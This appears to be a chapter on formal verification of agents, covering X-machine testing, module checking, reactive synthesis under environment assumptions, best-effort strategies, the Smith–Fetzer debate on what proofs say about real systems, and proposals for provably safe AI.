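Other researchers have relaxed the theorem's premises one at a time. *Testing data processing-oriented systems from stream X-machine models* (2008) reports a version for models that are not input complete. Such versions need a cover that can be run with normal inputs, so for the beamer we would replace "charge, beam" with "charge, charge, charge, beam". They also need sequences of normal inputs that distinguish the states, but no such sequence exists for "ready" and "charging" at the same charge.

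*Complete deterministic stream X-machine testing* (Ipate, 2004) removes the need to prove the functions correct beforehand. Its test sets check the functions together with the connections between them. The functions must still be restricted in some way, because a finite number of tests can't try infinitely many memory values. The faulty charge function above would be easy to find in a beamer with four possible charges, but much harder to rule out in a machine with a continuous range.

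People who write specifications often want to leave choices to the programmer, which a deterministic model doesn't allow. For example, a specification might let the beamer either reject a surplus press of "charge" with a message or ignore it silently. *Generating Test Sets from Non-Deterministic Stream X-Machines* (Ipate and Holcombe, 2000) extended the method to such models. According to Hierons and Harman, that version tests for equivalence, which means that the program must be able to show every behaviour the model allows. A beamer that always displays the message would fail, even though the specification permits this.

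Hierons and Harman test for conformance instead, so the program may leave out behaviour the model allows but may not add any. The W-method no longer works, because a conforming program can have quite a different structure from the model. They replace it with state counting, which uses the number of states a test has visited to determine when the test is long enough. The program still has to be deterministic.

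To test a system of several communicating machines, Gheorghe and Stannett combine the machines into one large stream X-machine and give every act of communication an artificial input and output, so that the tester can trigger and observe it. Nondeterminism is hard to avoid when machines communicate, so they use the version of the method for nondeterministic machines.

With so many variants, mistakes are a concern in both the proofs and the programs that generate the tests. Robert Sachtleben and colleagues have used Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof, to verify the W-method and several related methods for finite state machines, including one based on state counting. Isabelle can also turn the verified algorithms into test generators. The proofs cover plain finite state machines, so for an X-machine they support the part of the argument about the associated automaton, but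 not the translation from functions to inputs.

### Random and learned programs

If the program behaves randomly, it can pass a test once and fail the same test later. Suppose a beamer randomly ignores one press of "reset" in 1,000. Six of the 26 tests for a program without extra states use "reset", once each. The faulty beamer passes all six with a probability of 0.999⁶, or about 99.4%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the fault, we would need about 3,000 presses of "reset", or 500 runs of the whole suite.

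Even then, we would have only statistical evidence about how often the fault occurs, and only if the presses are independent. Testing methods for nondeterministic programs usually assume that repeating a test often enough will produce every possible response. This assumption is reasonable for a coin toss but not for a fault that depends on a rare coincidence of timing.

Learned programs, such as neural networks, are hard to test even when they are deterministic. They aren't built from a known set of processing functions that could be proved correct in advance. Testing one input from each category isn't enough either, because a network may respond correctly to two camera images and wrongly to a third that looks almost the same.

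The bound on states also becomes useless. A language model responds to the whole preceding text, and any two texts may lead to different behaviour later. Ten tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 give 10⁵⁰ possible texts, each of which may be a separate state. Most agents built on language models also choose their words partly at random, so tests have to be repeated. Further training may change any response, so earlier results don't carry over to the new version.

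An engineer can still use this method to test an ordinary program placed between the learned component and the machine. Suppose a neural network outputs commands to charge and to beam, and a conventional controller takes these commands as inputs in place of button presses. If the controller meets the theorem's premises, passing the tests proves that it responds as the model does to any sequence of commands, including bad ones. It doesn't prove that the network sends the beam command at the right moment.

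## Stating what is assumed about an open environment

A controller that has passed its tests responds to every sequence of commands as the model does. This is enough to guarantee some requirements, such as that the beamer's charge stays at or below 30 mV whatever the nurse presses. Other requirements also depend on what the nurse does. "The beam always eventually goes off" is true only if somebody presses "reset", so a guarantee of this kind is incomplete without its assumptions about the environment.

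### Three questions about one property

Suppose user 1 of the shared computer runs a program that takes resource 1, then takes resource 2, then finishes, and tries again whenever a resource isn't available. Does user 1 eventually finish? We can ask this in three ways:

- Does user 1 finish in one particular environment? If the operating system and user 2 never take anything, yes, at the third step. Once somebody has modelled the environment, ordinary model checking can settle this.
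- Does user 1 finish in every environment? No, because the operating system may take resource 2 and keep it.
- Is there some other program with which user 1 would finish in every environment? Again no, for the same reason.

A program may violate a requirement in some environments even though another program would satisfy it in all of them. Suppose users cannot drop resources, and the two users must never get stuck with one resource each. The program above can violate this requirement, because user 2 may take resource 2 just after user 1 has taken resource 1. A program that never takes anything satisfies it in every environment. An agent can often meet a safety requirement by doing nothing, so it is worth pairing the requirement with a liveness property.

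### Module checking

Module checking decides whether a system has a property in every environment. *On the Complexity of ATL and ATL\* Module Checking* (Bozzelli and Murano, 2017) describes it using a model in which the system determines the next step at system states and the environment determines it at environment states. We unfold the model into the tree of all its runs. The environment may cut off branches at each environment state as long as one remains, but all branches at system states stay. The system passes if the property is true in every tree that can result. There are usually infinitely many such trees, because the environment can choose differently each time a run returns to the same state.

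The uncut tree belongs to the most permissive environment, which allows everything. To check that a property holds on all paths in every environment, we need to check only this tree, because cutting adds no paths. This check is not enough for a property that must hold on some path, because cutting can remove every path that satisfies it, as happened in the coffee machine example when no customer ordered white coffee.

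The beamer is another example. It satisfies AG EF(ready) under model checking but fails the module check, because the nurse makes all the choices, and a nurse who starts the beam and never presses "reset" leaves a tree in which the machine never becomes ready again. The hospital probably wants the machine to be ready in the next state whenever somebody presses "reset". This is a property of all paths, and it is true in every environment.

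We can check EF p without looking at all the trees by working backwards from the states where p is true. Starting with the set of those states, we add a system state if at least one of its successors is in the set, but an environment state only if all its successors are. We repeat this until nothing changes. EF p is true in every environment if the final set contains the initial state, and AG EF p is true in every environment if the set contains every reachable state. For the beamer, with "ready" as p, the set never grows beyond "ready". Kupferman and colleagues found that existing model checkers can check all-path, "possibly" and "always possibly" properties of open systems, either as they are or with easy adjustments.

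Other properties that mention "some path" are much harder to check.

| Logic | Model checking | Module checking |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| CTL | PTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| CTL* (CTL with freely combined operators) | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

EXPTIME means that the time can grow exponentially with the size of the input, and 2EXPTIME means that it can grow like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which is about 4.3 billion for n = 5. This growth comes mostly from the size of the formula. For a CTL formula of fixed size, module checking takes only polynomial time in the size of the model.

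That changes if the environment cannot see everything. In *Module Checking Revisited*, Kupferman and Vardi give the example of a sandwich machine whose customers choose between ham and cheese but cannot see which is fresh. Such an environment has to make the same choice in any two situations that look the same to it. Choices in distant parts of the tree are therefore linked, and for CTL the time for module checking becomes exponential in the size of the model as well. Kupferman and Vardi also show that to check ψ only in environments that satisfy an assumption φ, we can module-check φ → ψ. If the machine is in a vegetarian village, for instance, φ can be the assumption that nobody orders ham.

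### Reactive synthesis

Pnueli and Rosner (1989), in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module*, studied how to construct a program that satisfies an LTL specification in every environment. We can picture this as a game. In each round, the environment sets the inputs and the program sets the outputs, and the two together produce an infinite run. A strategy chooses the next move from the history so far. If π(σ, τ) is the run produced by program strategy σ and environment strategy τ, then σ realizes the specification φ when

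π(σ, τ) satisfies φ for every environment strategy τ.

A specification can be free of contradictions and still have no such strategy. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs*, distinguishes inconsistent specifications from those that require clairvoyance. A specification requires clairvoyance if, for example, a lamp must be lit exactly when somebody is going to press a button in the next step. Many runs satisfy this requirement, but no program can reliably produce them.

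LTL synthesis is 2EXPTIME-complete. Pnueli traces the two exponentials to the two steps of the standard construction, which translates the formula into a nondeterministic automaton and then makes it deterministic. Engineers often use a restricted class of specifications called GR(1) instead. It allows rules about single steps and conditions of the form "always eventually p", and synthesis for it is efficient.

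In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F g means that the agents in group A have a joint strategy that eventually makes g true, whatever the other agents do. In *Reasoning about actions meets strategic logics*, Herzig, Lorini and Walther connect ATL to action descriptions and use the operator ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ to define planning. Their definition corrects the one in the logic behind TEAL, under which user 2 could "plan" for the operating system to drop a resource.

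They do require that two agents never at the same time have available actions that change the same fluent. Rules T1 and T3 of the shared computer break this condition once each rule states, as suggested earlier, that the other parties do not have the resource afterwards. Simultaneous claims therefore need separate treatment here too.

Bozzelli and Murano report that module checking is not a special case of model checking for ATL, although researchers long believed it was. In module checking, the environment can leave several branches open and cannot later restore those it has cut. The two problems can be combined by asking whether a group of agents has a strategy however the environment restricts itself. This combined problem is EXPTIME-complete for ATL, as module checking is for CTL. Bozzelli and Murano proved that it is 3EXPTIME-complete for ATL*, an extension of ATL, correcting an earlier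 claim that it was no harder than module checking for CTL*.

### Can user 1 always finish?

We now work out what user 1 needs from the others. We use rules T1 to T6, the rule that lets any party drop a resource, and the constraints that limit each resource to at most one holder. We leave out C7, the constraint that keeps the two users from getting stuck. Each party performs at most one action per step. Nobody can inspect the operating system's own rules, so we have to assume everything we need from it.

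Without any assumptions, this run is possible:

| Time | Action | r1 | r2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u1 takes r1; os takes r2 | free | free |
| 2 onwards | none | u1 | os |

T2 is never eligible because resource 2 is never free after time 1, and T5 is never eligible because user 1 never has both resources. User 1 cannot change this, so no strategy exists. We add assumptions until a strategy exists. In the formulas, r stands for either resource.

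**A1. Nobody takes a resource away from user 1.** Without A1, the operating system could take resource 1 away each time user 1 was about to hold both resources. A1 still allows the run above, because nobody takes a resource away in it.

**A2. The operating system eventually releases every resource it holds:** G(os has r → F free(r)). This excludes the run above, but user 2 can now take resource 2 and keep it.

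**A3. User 2 does the same:** G(u2 has r → F free(r)). Nobody else can keep a resource for ever any more, and it is tempting to stop here. User 1 may still wait for ever:

| Time | Action | r1 | r2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u1 takes r1; os takes r2 | free | free |
| 2 | os drops r2 | u1 | os |
| 3 | u1 and os both take r2; os gets it | u1 | free |
| 4 | os drops r2 | u1 | os |
| 5 | u1 and os both take r2; os gets it | u1 | free |

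The last two lines repeat forever. The operating system releases resource 2 infinitely often, as A2 requires, but User 1 claims it whenever it is free and always loses. Gabbay and colleagues resolve such conflicts by nondeterministic choice, so the rules allow the same party to win every time.

**A4. If user 1 claims a free resource again and again, some of the claims succeed:** GF(free(r) ∧ exec(u1 takes r)) → GF(u1 has r). This is a form of strong fairness, which *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) defines as the requirement that any choice available to the environment infinitely often must occur infinitely often.

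User 1 can now follow a strategy of claiming resource 1 whenever it is free, keeping it, then claiming resource 2 whenever that is free, and finishing. To see that this works, suppose user 1 never got resource 1. By A2 and A3, the resource would be free infinitely often. User 1 would claim it each time, and by A4 some claim would succeed, which contradicts the supposition. By A1, user 1 keeps resource 1, and the same argument applies to resource 2.

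If a fair coin decided each simultaneous claim, A4 would hold with probability 1. In *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2018) point out that random fairness and logical fairness are equivalent when the goal is to reach some state, as here, but can differ for other LTL goals.

The guarantee has no deadline. To get one, we need deadlines in the assumptions. Suppose a resource that user 1 lacks is never occupied for more than k steps in a row, and user 1 never loses more than m claims in a row. Getting one resource then takes at most (m + 1)(k + 1) steps, and finishing takes at most

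2(m + 1)(k + 1) + 1

steps. For k = 10 and m = 2, that is 67. These assumptions are safety properties, so they are also easier to check in operation.

### Too weak, too strong

Small differences in wording can decide whether an assumption is sufficient. Chatterjee and colleagues found this when specifying hardware. In a simplified version of their example, the system must eventually grant every request, in the next step or later, but it must not issue a grant in the step after a "cancel" signal or another grant. If the environment always sends "cancel", the system can never grant a request.

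Assuming that the environment never cancels is sufficient but far too strong, since a program built on that assumption could ignore the cancel signal altogether. A more modest assumption is that after each request, "cancel" is eventually off:

G(request → F ¬cancel)

This assumption is too weak, because "eventually" includes the present. Suppose a request arrives at step 0 with "cancel" off, which fulfils the assumption. If the system doesn't grant at step 1, the environment cancels from then on, and the request remains unanswered. If the system does grant at step 1, the environment sends a second request at that step with "cancel" off, then cancels from step 2 on. The system is not allowed to grant at step 2, because it has just granted, or at any later step, because of the cancellations. Adding "next" before "eventually" (G(request → XF ¬cancel)) makes the assumption sufficient.

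Some specifications have several weakest sufficient assumptions that we cannot merge into one. Chatterjee and colleagues give a formula that amounts to waiting at one of two bus stops until a bus comes there, without changing stops. "A bus will come to stop 1" is sufficient, and so is "a bus will come to stop 2". "A bus will come to one of the stops" is not, because the traveller doesn't know where to wait.

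The assumptions for user 1 aren't the weakest either. The strategy claims a resource at every opportunity, so for each resource we can replace A2, A3 and A4 with a single condition:

GF(u1 has r ∨ (free(r) ∧ ¬exec(u1 takes r)))

In words, user 1 infinitely often either has the resource or passes up a chance to claim it. The strategy never passes up a chance while user 1 needs the resource, so user 1 must get it. This assumption is weaker than A2 to A4 together, because it lets the others ignore a user who claims only now and then. Unlike A4, it also fits GR(1).

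Chatterjee and colleagues' algorithm automatically derives assumptions from a specification. It first forbids environment moves that would make the goal impossible even if the environment cooperated fully, then adds fairness conditions to some of the remaining moves. If users could not drop resources, the first step would forbid user 2 to take one resource once user 1 has taken the other, which is much of what C7 does. Finding the smallest set of fairness conditions is NP-hard, so the algorithm instead finds a set from which it can't remove any condition.

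### Assumptions that nobody can satisfy

If the assumptions contradict each other, anything follows from them. Suppose one engineer writes that the operating system always eventually releases resource 2, and another writes that it takes resource 2 for maintenance at the start and never gives it back. No environment satisfies both assumptions, so "User 1 finishes in every environment that satisfies the assumptions" is true of every program, including one that does nothing.

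Aminof and colleagues accept a formula as an environment assumption only if some environment strategy makes it true whatever the agent does. "User 1 eventually drops resource 1" fails this test even though it is true in many runs, because user 1, not the environment, decides whether to drop the resource. A1 to A4 pass, since an environment that never takes anything satisfies all four. For LTL formulas in general, the test is 2EXPTIME-complete, as hard as synthesis.

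Aminof and colleagues also examined the usual shortcut of synthesizing a strategy for the implication "assumption → goal". The implication is a stricter requirement on a given strategy than achieving the goal under the assumption. Suppose the environment controls a bell and moves first, and the agent controls a door. Let the assumption ω be "if the bell rings, the door opens" and the goal γ be "if the bell rings, the door stays shut". An environment that must make ω true whatever the agent does can never ring the bell, because the agent might leave the door shut. Every agent strategy therefore achieves γ against such environments. But a strategy of always opening the door violates ω → γ in a run where the bell rings. Aminof and colleagues proved that if any strategy achieves the goal under the assumption, some strategy also satisfies the implication, so ordinary synthesis tools can solve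 the problem.

### Agents that break their own assumptions

An implication is also true when its left side is false, and an agent may be able to make that side false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win provided no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player.

One formal example is a system that must grant each request in the next step. The assumptions are that the environment keeps making requests for ever and never repeats a request before receiving a grant. If the system never grants anything, the environment cannot satisfy both assumptions, so the system meets its specification despite being useless.

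On the shared computer, the same thing can happen without any trickery. Suppose again that users can't drop resources, and user 1 follows the strategy above. If user 1 takes resource 1 and user 2 then takes resource 2, they reach the livelock described earlier, and user 2 can never release resource 2. User 1's own strategy has then helped to make A3 false. Because A3 is false, the statement "If A1 to A4 hold, user 1 finishes" is still true, even though user 1 waits for ever.

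The test for legitimate assumptions rejects the example of Bloem and colleagues, since no environment can keep sending requests to a system that never grants them. It doesn't reject this one, because User 2 could have satisfied A3 by never taking a resource, although such a user could do little with the computer. Adding C7 solves the problem, because whichever user goes first can then finish as long as the operating system cooperates.

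GR(1) synthesis excludes the useless program above by requiring the system to keep its safety guarantees at least until the environment has broken a safety assumption. But if the only guarantee is that every request is eventually granted, the system can again refuse every request, because it doesn't violate the guarantee at any particular step. Bloem and colleagues also describe a more direct requirement, that the system never prevent the environment from meeting the assumptions made about it.

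A subtler fault is laziness, where a system stops trying to meet its guarantees once an assumption fails. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If more arrive, the implication from assumptions to guarantees is true whatever happens next, so the program could stop serving planes altogether and still satisfy its specification. It would be better to ignore the surplus plane or respond a little more slowly. Some synthesis methods therefore require the system to tolerate up to k violations between periods of normal behaviour, if those periods are long enough for it to recover.

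### When no strategy wins

Ordinary synthesis returns no program if no strategy achieves the goal in every environment. *Best-Effort Synthesis* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2021) shows how to compute a best-effort strategy instead, which is one that no other strategy strictly dominates. One strategy strictly dominates another if it achieves the goal against every environment strategy that the other does, and against at least one more. A best-effort strategy always exists. If some strategies achieve the goal in every environment, they are exactly the best-effort ones. For LTL, computing a best-effort strategy is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same as ordinary synthesis.

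*LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) describes how a best-effort strategy behaves after any history. If the strategy can force the goal from there, it does. Otherwise, if the goal is still possible with the environment's help, it acts so that such help would lead to the goal. If the goal has become impossible, it may take any permitted action.

We can sort the 16 situations of the shared computer this way. Suppose users can't drop resources, the operating system takes only free resources but can drop them, and we assume nothing about when anybody acts. User 1 can force success in one situation, where it already has both resources. In 13 others it can succeed only with help. In the remaining two, each user has one resource, and success is impossible. Claiming free resources and finishing as soon as possible is a best-effort strategy, but never claiming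 anything isn't, because it fails in every situation.

However, "best effort" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds. A program that does nothing for 1,000 steps and then starts claiming resources is also a best-effort strategy. Some conceivable operating system gives resources only to users who have waited 1,000 steps, and there the waiting program succeeds while one that claims resources immediately fails. Neither program dominates the other, and the definition doesn't take into account which operating system is more likely. Assumptions are therefore useful even when they can't guarantee the goal, because they exclude such peculiar environments from the comparison.

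Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues extended the method to several assumptions at once, which may contradict each other. An engineer who doesn't know whether maintenance is short or endless can look for one strategy that is best-effort under each assumption separately. Finding such a strategy is also 2EXPTIME-complete.

The method has become practical for planning, where an action description limits what the environment can do. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) reports only a small overhead over searching for winning strategies. It uses LTLf, a version of LTL for finite runs, which suits tasks that end. *FONDANT* (2026) builds a best-effort policy from a strong policy, which wins wherever winning is certain, and a weak policy, which can reach the goal if events turn out well. The agent follows the weak policy until it reaches a state where the strong one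 applies.

The 2025 work on multi-tier goals handles increasingly demanding goals, such as finishing at all and finishing within 20 steps. The agent secures as many of them as it can and remains ready to achieve more if the environment helps. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) defines best effort for several agents that share a process, either for all of them jointly or for one agent given its peers' strategies. The individual version would suit our two users, but what is best for user 1 then depends on what user 2 does.

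An engineer can also change the goal instead of the strategy. If a GR(1) specification has no winning strategy, the environment has a counter-strategy that leads to a violation whatever the system does. For the shared computer, one counter-strategy is to take resource 2 and never release it. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) is about adapting such specifications until a winning strategy exists. The counter-strategy is itself useful because it describes exactly the behaviour that a missing assumption would have to exclude.

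## What a proof about a model says about the real agent

A strategy that succeeds in every environment the engineer has described can still fail in one the engineer never thought of. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) saw no reason to think that a proof that the station's program was correct would have prevented the false alarm.

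### Smith: two descriptions that agree

Smith's argument runs as follows:

1. Every program acts on a model of the world, and every model leaves things out.
2. Engineers write both the specification and the program in the terms of that model.
3. A proof of correctness shows that any system that obeys the program satisfies the specification.
4. The proof therefore compares two descriptions with each other, and neither of them with the world.
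5. So a program can be provably correct and still do the wrong thing.

The designers of the system at Thule had not thought of the moon, so it would have been missing from both the specification and the program, and the two would still have agreed. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this agreement "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

The specification can also miss what its author wanted. Suppose we ask for a program that takes a number C and finds A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, a provably correct program may return 1 and 14. If we add that neither A nor B may be 1, it may return −1 and −14. If we then rule out negative numbers, no program can satisfy the specification for a prime number. A specification for a physical object can never list every requirement or assumption. A refrigerator should stay between 3 and 6 degrees, but it also shouldn't eject projectiles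 when somebody opens the door, and it can't be expected to stay cold with a toaster running inside.

Simulation leaves the same gap between the model and the real agent, because engineers build simulators from the same kind of model. A simulator of the Thule station that left out the moon would not have reproduced the false alarm.

The X-ray beamer has the same problem. Our proof that its charge never exceeds 30 mV is about a number in the machine's memory, not the physical charge. If each press of "charge" adds 12 mV but the memory records 10, the screen shows 30 when the actual charge is 36. The patient then gets an overdose even though the proof is valid and the program matches the model.

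### Fetzer: no certainty about physical things

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more sweeping claim. According to Fetzer (1988), in *Program Verification*, a completely reliable method for guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". His argument has two premises:

- Deductive proof gives certainty only about abstract things, such as algorithms.
- A program running on a computer is a physical process, and we can learn how physical processes behave only from experience, which never gives certainty.

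It follows that no proof can guarantee what a running program will do.

Ten computer scientists replied angrily in *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989). They called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said he was attacking a straw man, since nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had promised one. Hoare had written in 1969 that all the consequences of executing a program could in principle be deduced from its text.

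In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, Barwise quoted Hoare's sentence without its qualification "in any given environment", and a reader, Richard Dudley, pointed out the omission. Barwise replied that "environment" is ambiguous. If it means the physical surroundings, Fetzer is right and the proof is impossible. The proof is possible for a mathematical description of those surroundings, but it is only as useful as the description is accurate.

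Other replies addressed the argument more directly. Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith) pointed out that engineers can carry a proof down to the level of logic gates, where the difference between a physical AND gate and the Boolean function is very small. They argued that anyone who thinks this difference is fatal would also have to reject mathematical models in physics. They aimed for accurate prediction, which is what we expect of a physical science.

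Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a short argument that refutes the claim that verification is impossible, taken literally. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is equivalent to "true", every program satisfies it, including programs running on real hardware, and the proof takes one step. The argument works only because the specification places no requirements on the program, so it does not help anyone who wants to know what the machine will do.

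Barwise best explains the dispute. He treats program verification as applied mathematics and says both camps tended to confuse a mathematical model with the thing it models. Predicting a satellite's orbit has the same limits, and nobody concludes that orbital mechanics is useless. By 1990 little disagreement remained. Fetzer wrote that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics, and that we cannot know whether a system performs as intended without testing it (Fetzer 1990). Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who had signed the letter, later came close to Smith's position. In a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, she wrote that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

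Smith's argument matters more in practice than Fetzer's. Fetzer worried about the computer, which engineers can model very well. The moon, the nurse and the other users are much harder to model. Barwise notes that a model of the user might have to include her beliefs about the program, her desires and how well she handles a mouse.

### When a proof does transfer

What survives of the debate fits in three lines. Let M be the model, R the real system and φ a property of all paths:

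- M satisfies φ.
- Every run of R, described in the terms of M, is a run of M.
- Therefore R satisfies φ.

A model checker can establish the first line, but only observation can support the second, which is a claim about the physical world. *Program and Code* makes a similar distinction, using "program" for the mathematical object and "code" for the executable one. It adds that a program always comes with a context of application, stated or not.

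As with the merged states of the beamer, M may allow runs that never happen, but it must not leave out runs that do.

Engineers can therefore make the second line easier to satisfy by assuming less. Suppose measurements show that the beamer's real charge is never more than 10% above the charge in its memory. If the maximum charge in memory is 30, the real charge can reach 33. Lowering that maximum to 27 limits the real charge to 29.7, which is within the original limit of 30. The proof now depends on the 10% bound, which a technician can measure and should measure again as the machine ages.

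In *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, a draft reply to Fetzer, McCarthy (1989) suggests writing two specifications for any program that interacts with the world. His example is a program that directs planes to land. The first specification relates the program's inputs to its outputs. For instance, the program clears a plane to land only after the previous one has reported leaving the runway. We can prove from the program's text that it meets this specification. The second specification is that the planes land safely, which also depends on sensors, radios, pilots who obey, and the absence of planes that don't use the system. With a mathematical theory of pilots and planes, we could prove that meeting the first specification is enough to meet the second, but we would need separate evidence for the theory.

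### Verifying decisions instead of outcomes

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, build a verification method on a similar division. They separate the part of a robot that makes decisions from the part that controls its motors, and they verify what the first part decides, given what it believes. Writing B p for "the agent believes p", they replace the property G ¬bad with

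G B(¬bad)

In words, the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. The paper also describes this as the agent never believing that something bad is happening, but that is weaker. An agent whose sensors have failed may have no belief either way, which satisfies the weaker property but violates the stronger one. For safety we normally want the stronger property.

The decision-making part is a program in a language with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. The model checker, AJPF, runs this program directly, so it doesn't rely on a separate model of the agent that could be wrong. Each time the agent acts, the checker branches to try every combination of the new beliefs and messages the engineers have listed, without needing a model of how the world produces them.

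Assumptions about the world are stated explicitly instead. In one example, a robot searches a three-by-three grid for a person buried in rubble. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees anyone, it eventually believes it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot finds the person, Dennis and colleagues had to assume that its sensors and motors work correctly and that the person stays still. If the person moved, the two could keep missing each other.

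Their most realistic case is a group of satellites in low Earth orbit. A ground station can see each satellite for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so the satellites have to manage by themselves. Each has thrusters in three directions, x, y and z, with two fuel lines per thruster. It must reach its place in a formation and switch fuel lines if one breaks. The team had already tested the program in simulation and on hardware in a laboratory. These are some of the results, from a laptop:

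| Property | What could vary | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If planning and carrying out plans succeed, the satellite eventually believes it is holding the middle position | no thruster fails | 33 | 10 s |
| On the same assumptions, it eventually believes this or believes a thruster is broken | any thruster may fail | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| If switching lines also repairs the thruster and no failure forces it to give up, it eventually believes it is holding the position | only x may fail | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
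| If all four satellites respond, the leader eventually believes they are in a line | replies from four satellites | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| The leader never believes it has put another satellite in the first one's place on the left | replies from four satellites | 1,563 | 10 min 53 s |
| If all four respond, then whenever the leader believes they are in a square, it later believes they are in a line | replies, changing formations | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

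The check exposed cases that the earlier testing had missed, such as a report of a broken thruster that arrived after the satellite had already abandoned its manoeuvre. The engineers added plans to handle these cases.

Verification was also slow. The run with 16,609 states covered about three and a half states per second, and a version of the third property with failures in all three thrusters was too large to check. In *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, Dennis, Fisher and Webster attribute the delay mainly to executing the program along every path. They have AJPF build the graph of states once and export it to Spin, a faster model checker, which can then check many properties on it.

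Dennis and colleagues treat reasoning as instantaneous, so new information can reach the satellite only when it acts. This matters in environments that change by themselves, because the proof doesn't apply if, for example, a thruster breaks while the real program is halfway through a decision.

### A verified driver that causes a crash

The third example is a cruise control agent that may accelerate only if it believes it is a safe distance behind the car in front. AJPF proved:

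G(accelerate → B safe)

"Safe" comes from a formula outside the agent, and Dennis and colleagues state that they assume its result is correct. To see how much depends on this, we can work the formula out. The following car has position x₁ and speed v₁, and the car in front has position x₂ and speed v₂. A is the following car's greatest acceleration, b the braking it can rely on, B the hardest the car in front can brake, and ε the longest time before the following car reacts. In the worst case, the following car accelerates for the whole of ε while the car in front brakes as hard as it can. The distance is safe if

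x₁ + v₁²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv₁) < x₂ + v₂²/(2B)

The version printed in the paper lacks the term εv₁, the distance the following car covers at its present speed before it reacts. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and brake at 6 m/s², A is 2 m/s² and ε is one second. The correct formula then requires a gap of more than 41.3 metres, but a controller programmed with the printed formula would accept any gap over 1.3 metres.

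With a gap of 10 metres, the agent now believes it is safe and accelerates. If the driver in front brakes hard at that moment, the front car stops after 75 metres, so the following car has 85 metres in which to stop. It needs 116, because it travels 31 metres before it reacts and another 85 while braking, and it crashes. The verified property remains true throughout, because the agent accelerated only when it believed it was safe. A dirty radar that overestimated the gap would have the same effect.

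The proof is still useful after such a crash. If the log shows that the agent believed "safe", investigators can skip the decision rules and examine the formula and the sensors.

Sensors are rarely perfect, so Dennis and colleagues would like to prove statements with probabilities. For example, they might prove that if sensors and actions are each 98% reliable, the agent avoids believing it is in a bad state in 97% of cases. Exporting the graph to Prism, a probabilistic model checker, is a step towards this. Such a proof would still cover only the agent's beliefs, and someone would have to measure the reliability of the sensors and actions.

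### Proofs for advanced AI

The same dispute has returned over AI systems far more capable than a cruise control. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes an approach with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

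Dalrymple and colleagues argue for proofs because testers can try only a small share of the situations that a very capable system will meet, and passing those tests gives no bound on what happens in the rest. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have to argue for explicit limits on the probability of disaster, and they want similar limits for AI. They accept proofs of a bound on probability where certainty is out of reach. The world model can include uncertainty, and it needs to be detailed only where safety depends on it.

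In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs won't provide strong guarantees about the physical world. Models of complicated physical systems are approximate, and engineers can't measure the starting conditions well enough to predict such systems for long. The threats that worry people most involve human bodies and societies, for which no adequate model exists. The recipient of a proof also can't tell from it what hardware and software are actually running, so somebody has to keep inspecting the machines.

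For a machine that makes DNA to order, a proof that it never makes a sequence on a given list is quite feasible, because this is a property of strings of letters. The difficulty lies in proving that it never makes anything harmful, which would require an exact definition of harm and a model of what every possible sequence does in a living body. For a system that talks to people, the model would have to cover how they respond to what they read. Smith made a similar distinction in 1985, observing that telephone companies can model connections and the volume of calls but not what people say to each other.

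Dalrymple and colleagues already make their guarantee relative to a world model, so Fetzer's argument doesn't refute them. The crux is how good the world model can be. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is at most p if the model is adequate, and the probability that the model is inadequate is q. Then

P(harm) ≤ p + q

If p is one in a million and q is one in a hundred, the bound is about 1%. A better proof could lower p to one in a billion, but the bound would still be about 1%, because only evidence about the model can lower q.

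AI systems can now write long computer-checked proofs, so lowering p takes much less work. They may also help to write world models, but those models still have to match measurements. The approach therefore looks promising for bounded tasks with well-understood physics, and much less so for a general assistant. The main public programme behind it, Safeguarded AI, started with bounded tasks, and its proposed applications included balancing an electricity grid. Dalrymple designed the programme, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for it.

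### Where each kind of error can be found

McCarthy lists other ways a verified program can fail: the machine may break, its manual may describe it wrongly, and the compiler or the proof checker may contain errors. The table lists these with the errors described so far.

| What is wrong | Example | What can detect it | How it can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | 30 mV is too much for patients | validation with people who know the job | the experts share the mistake |
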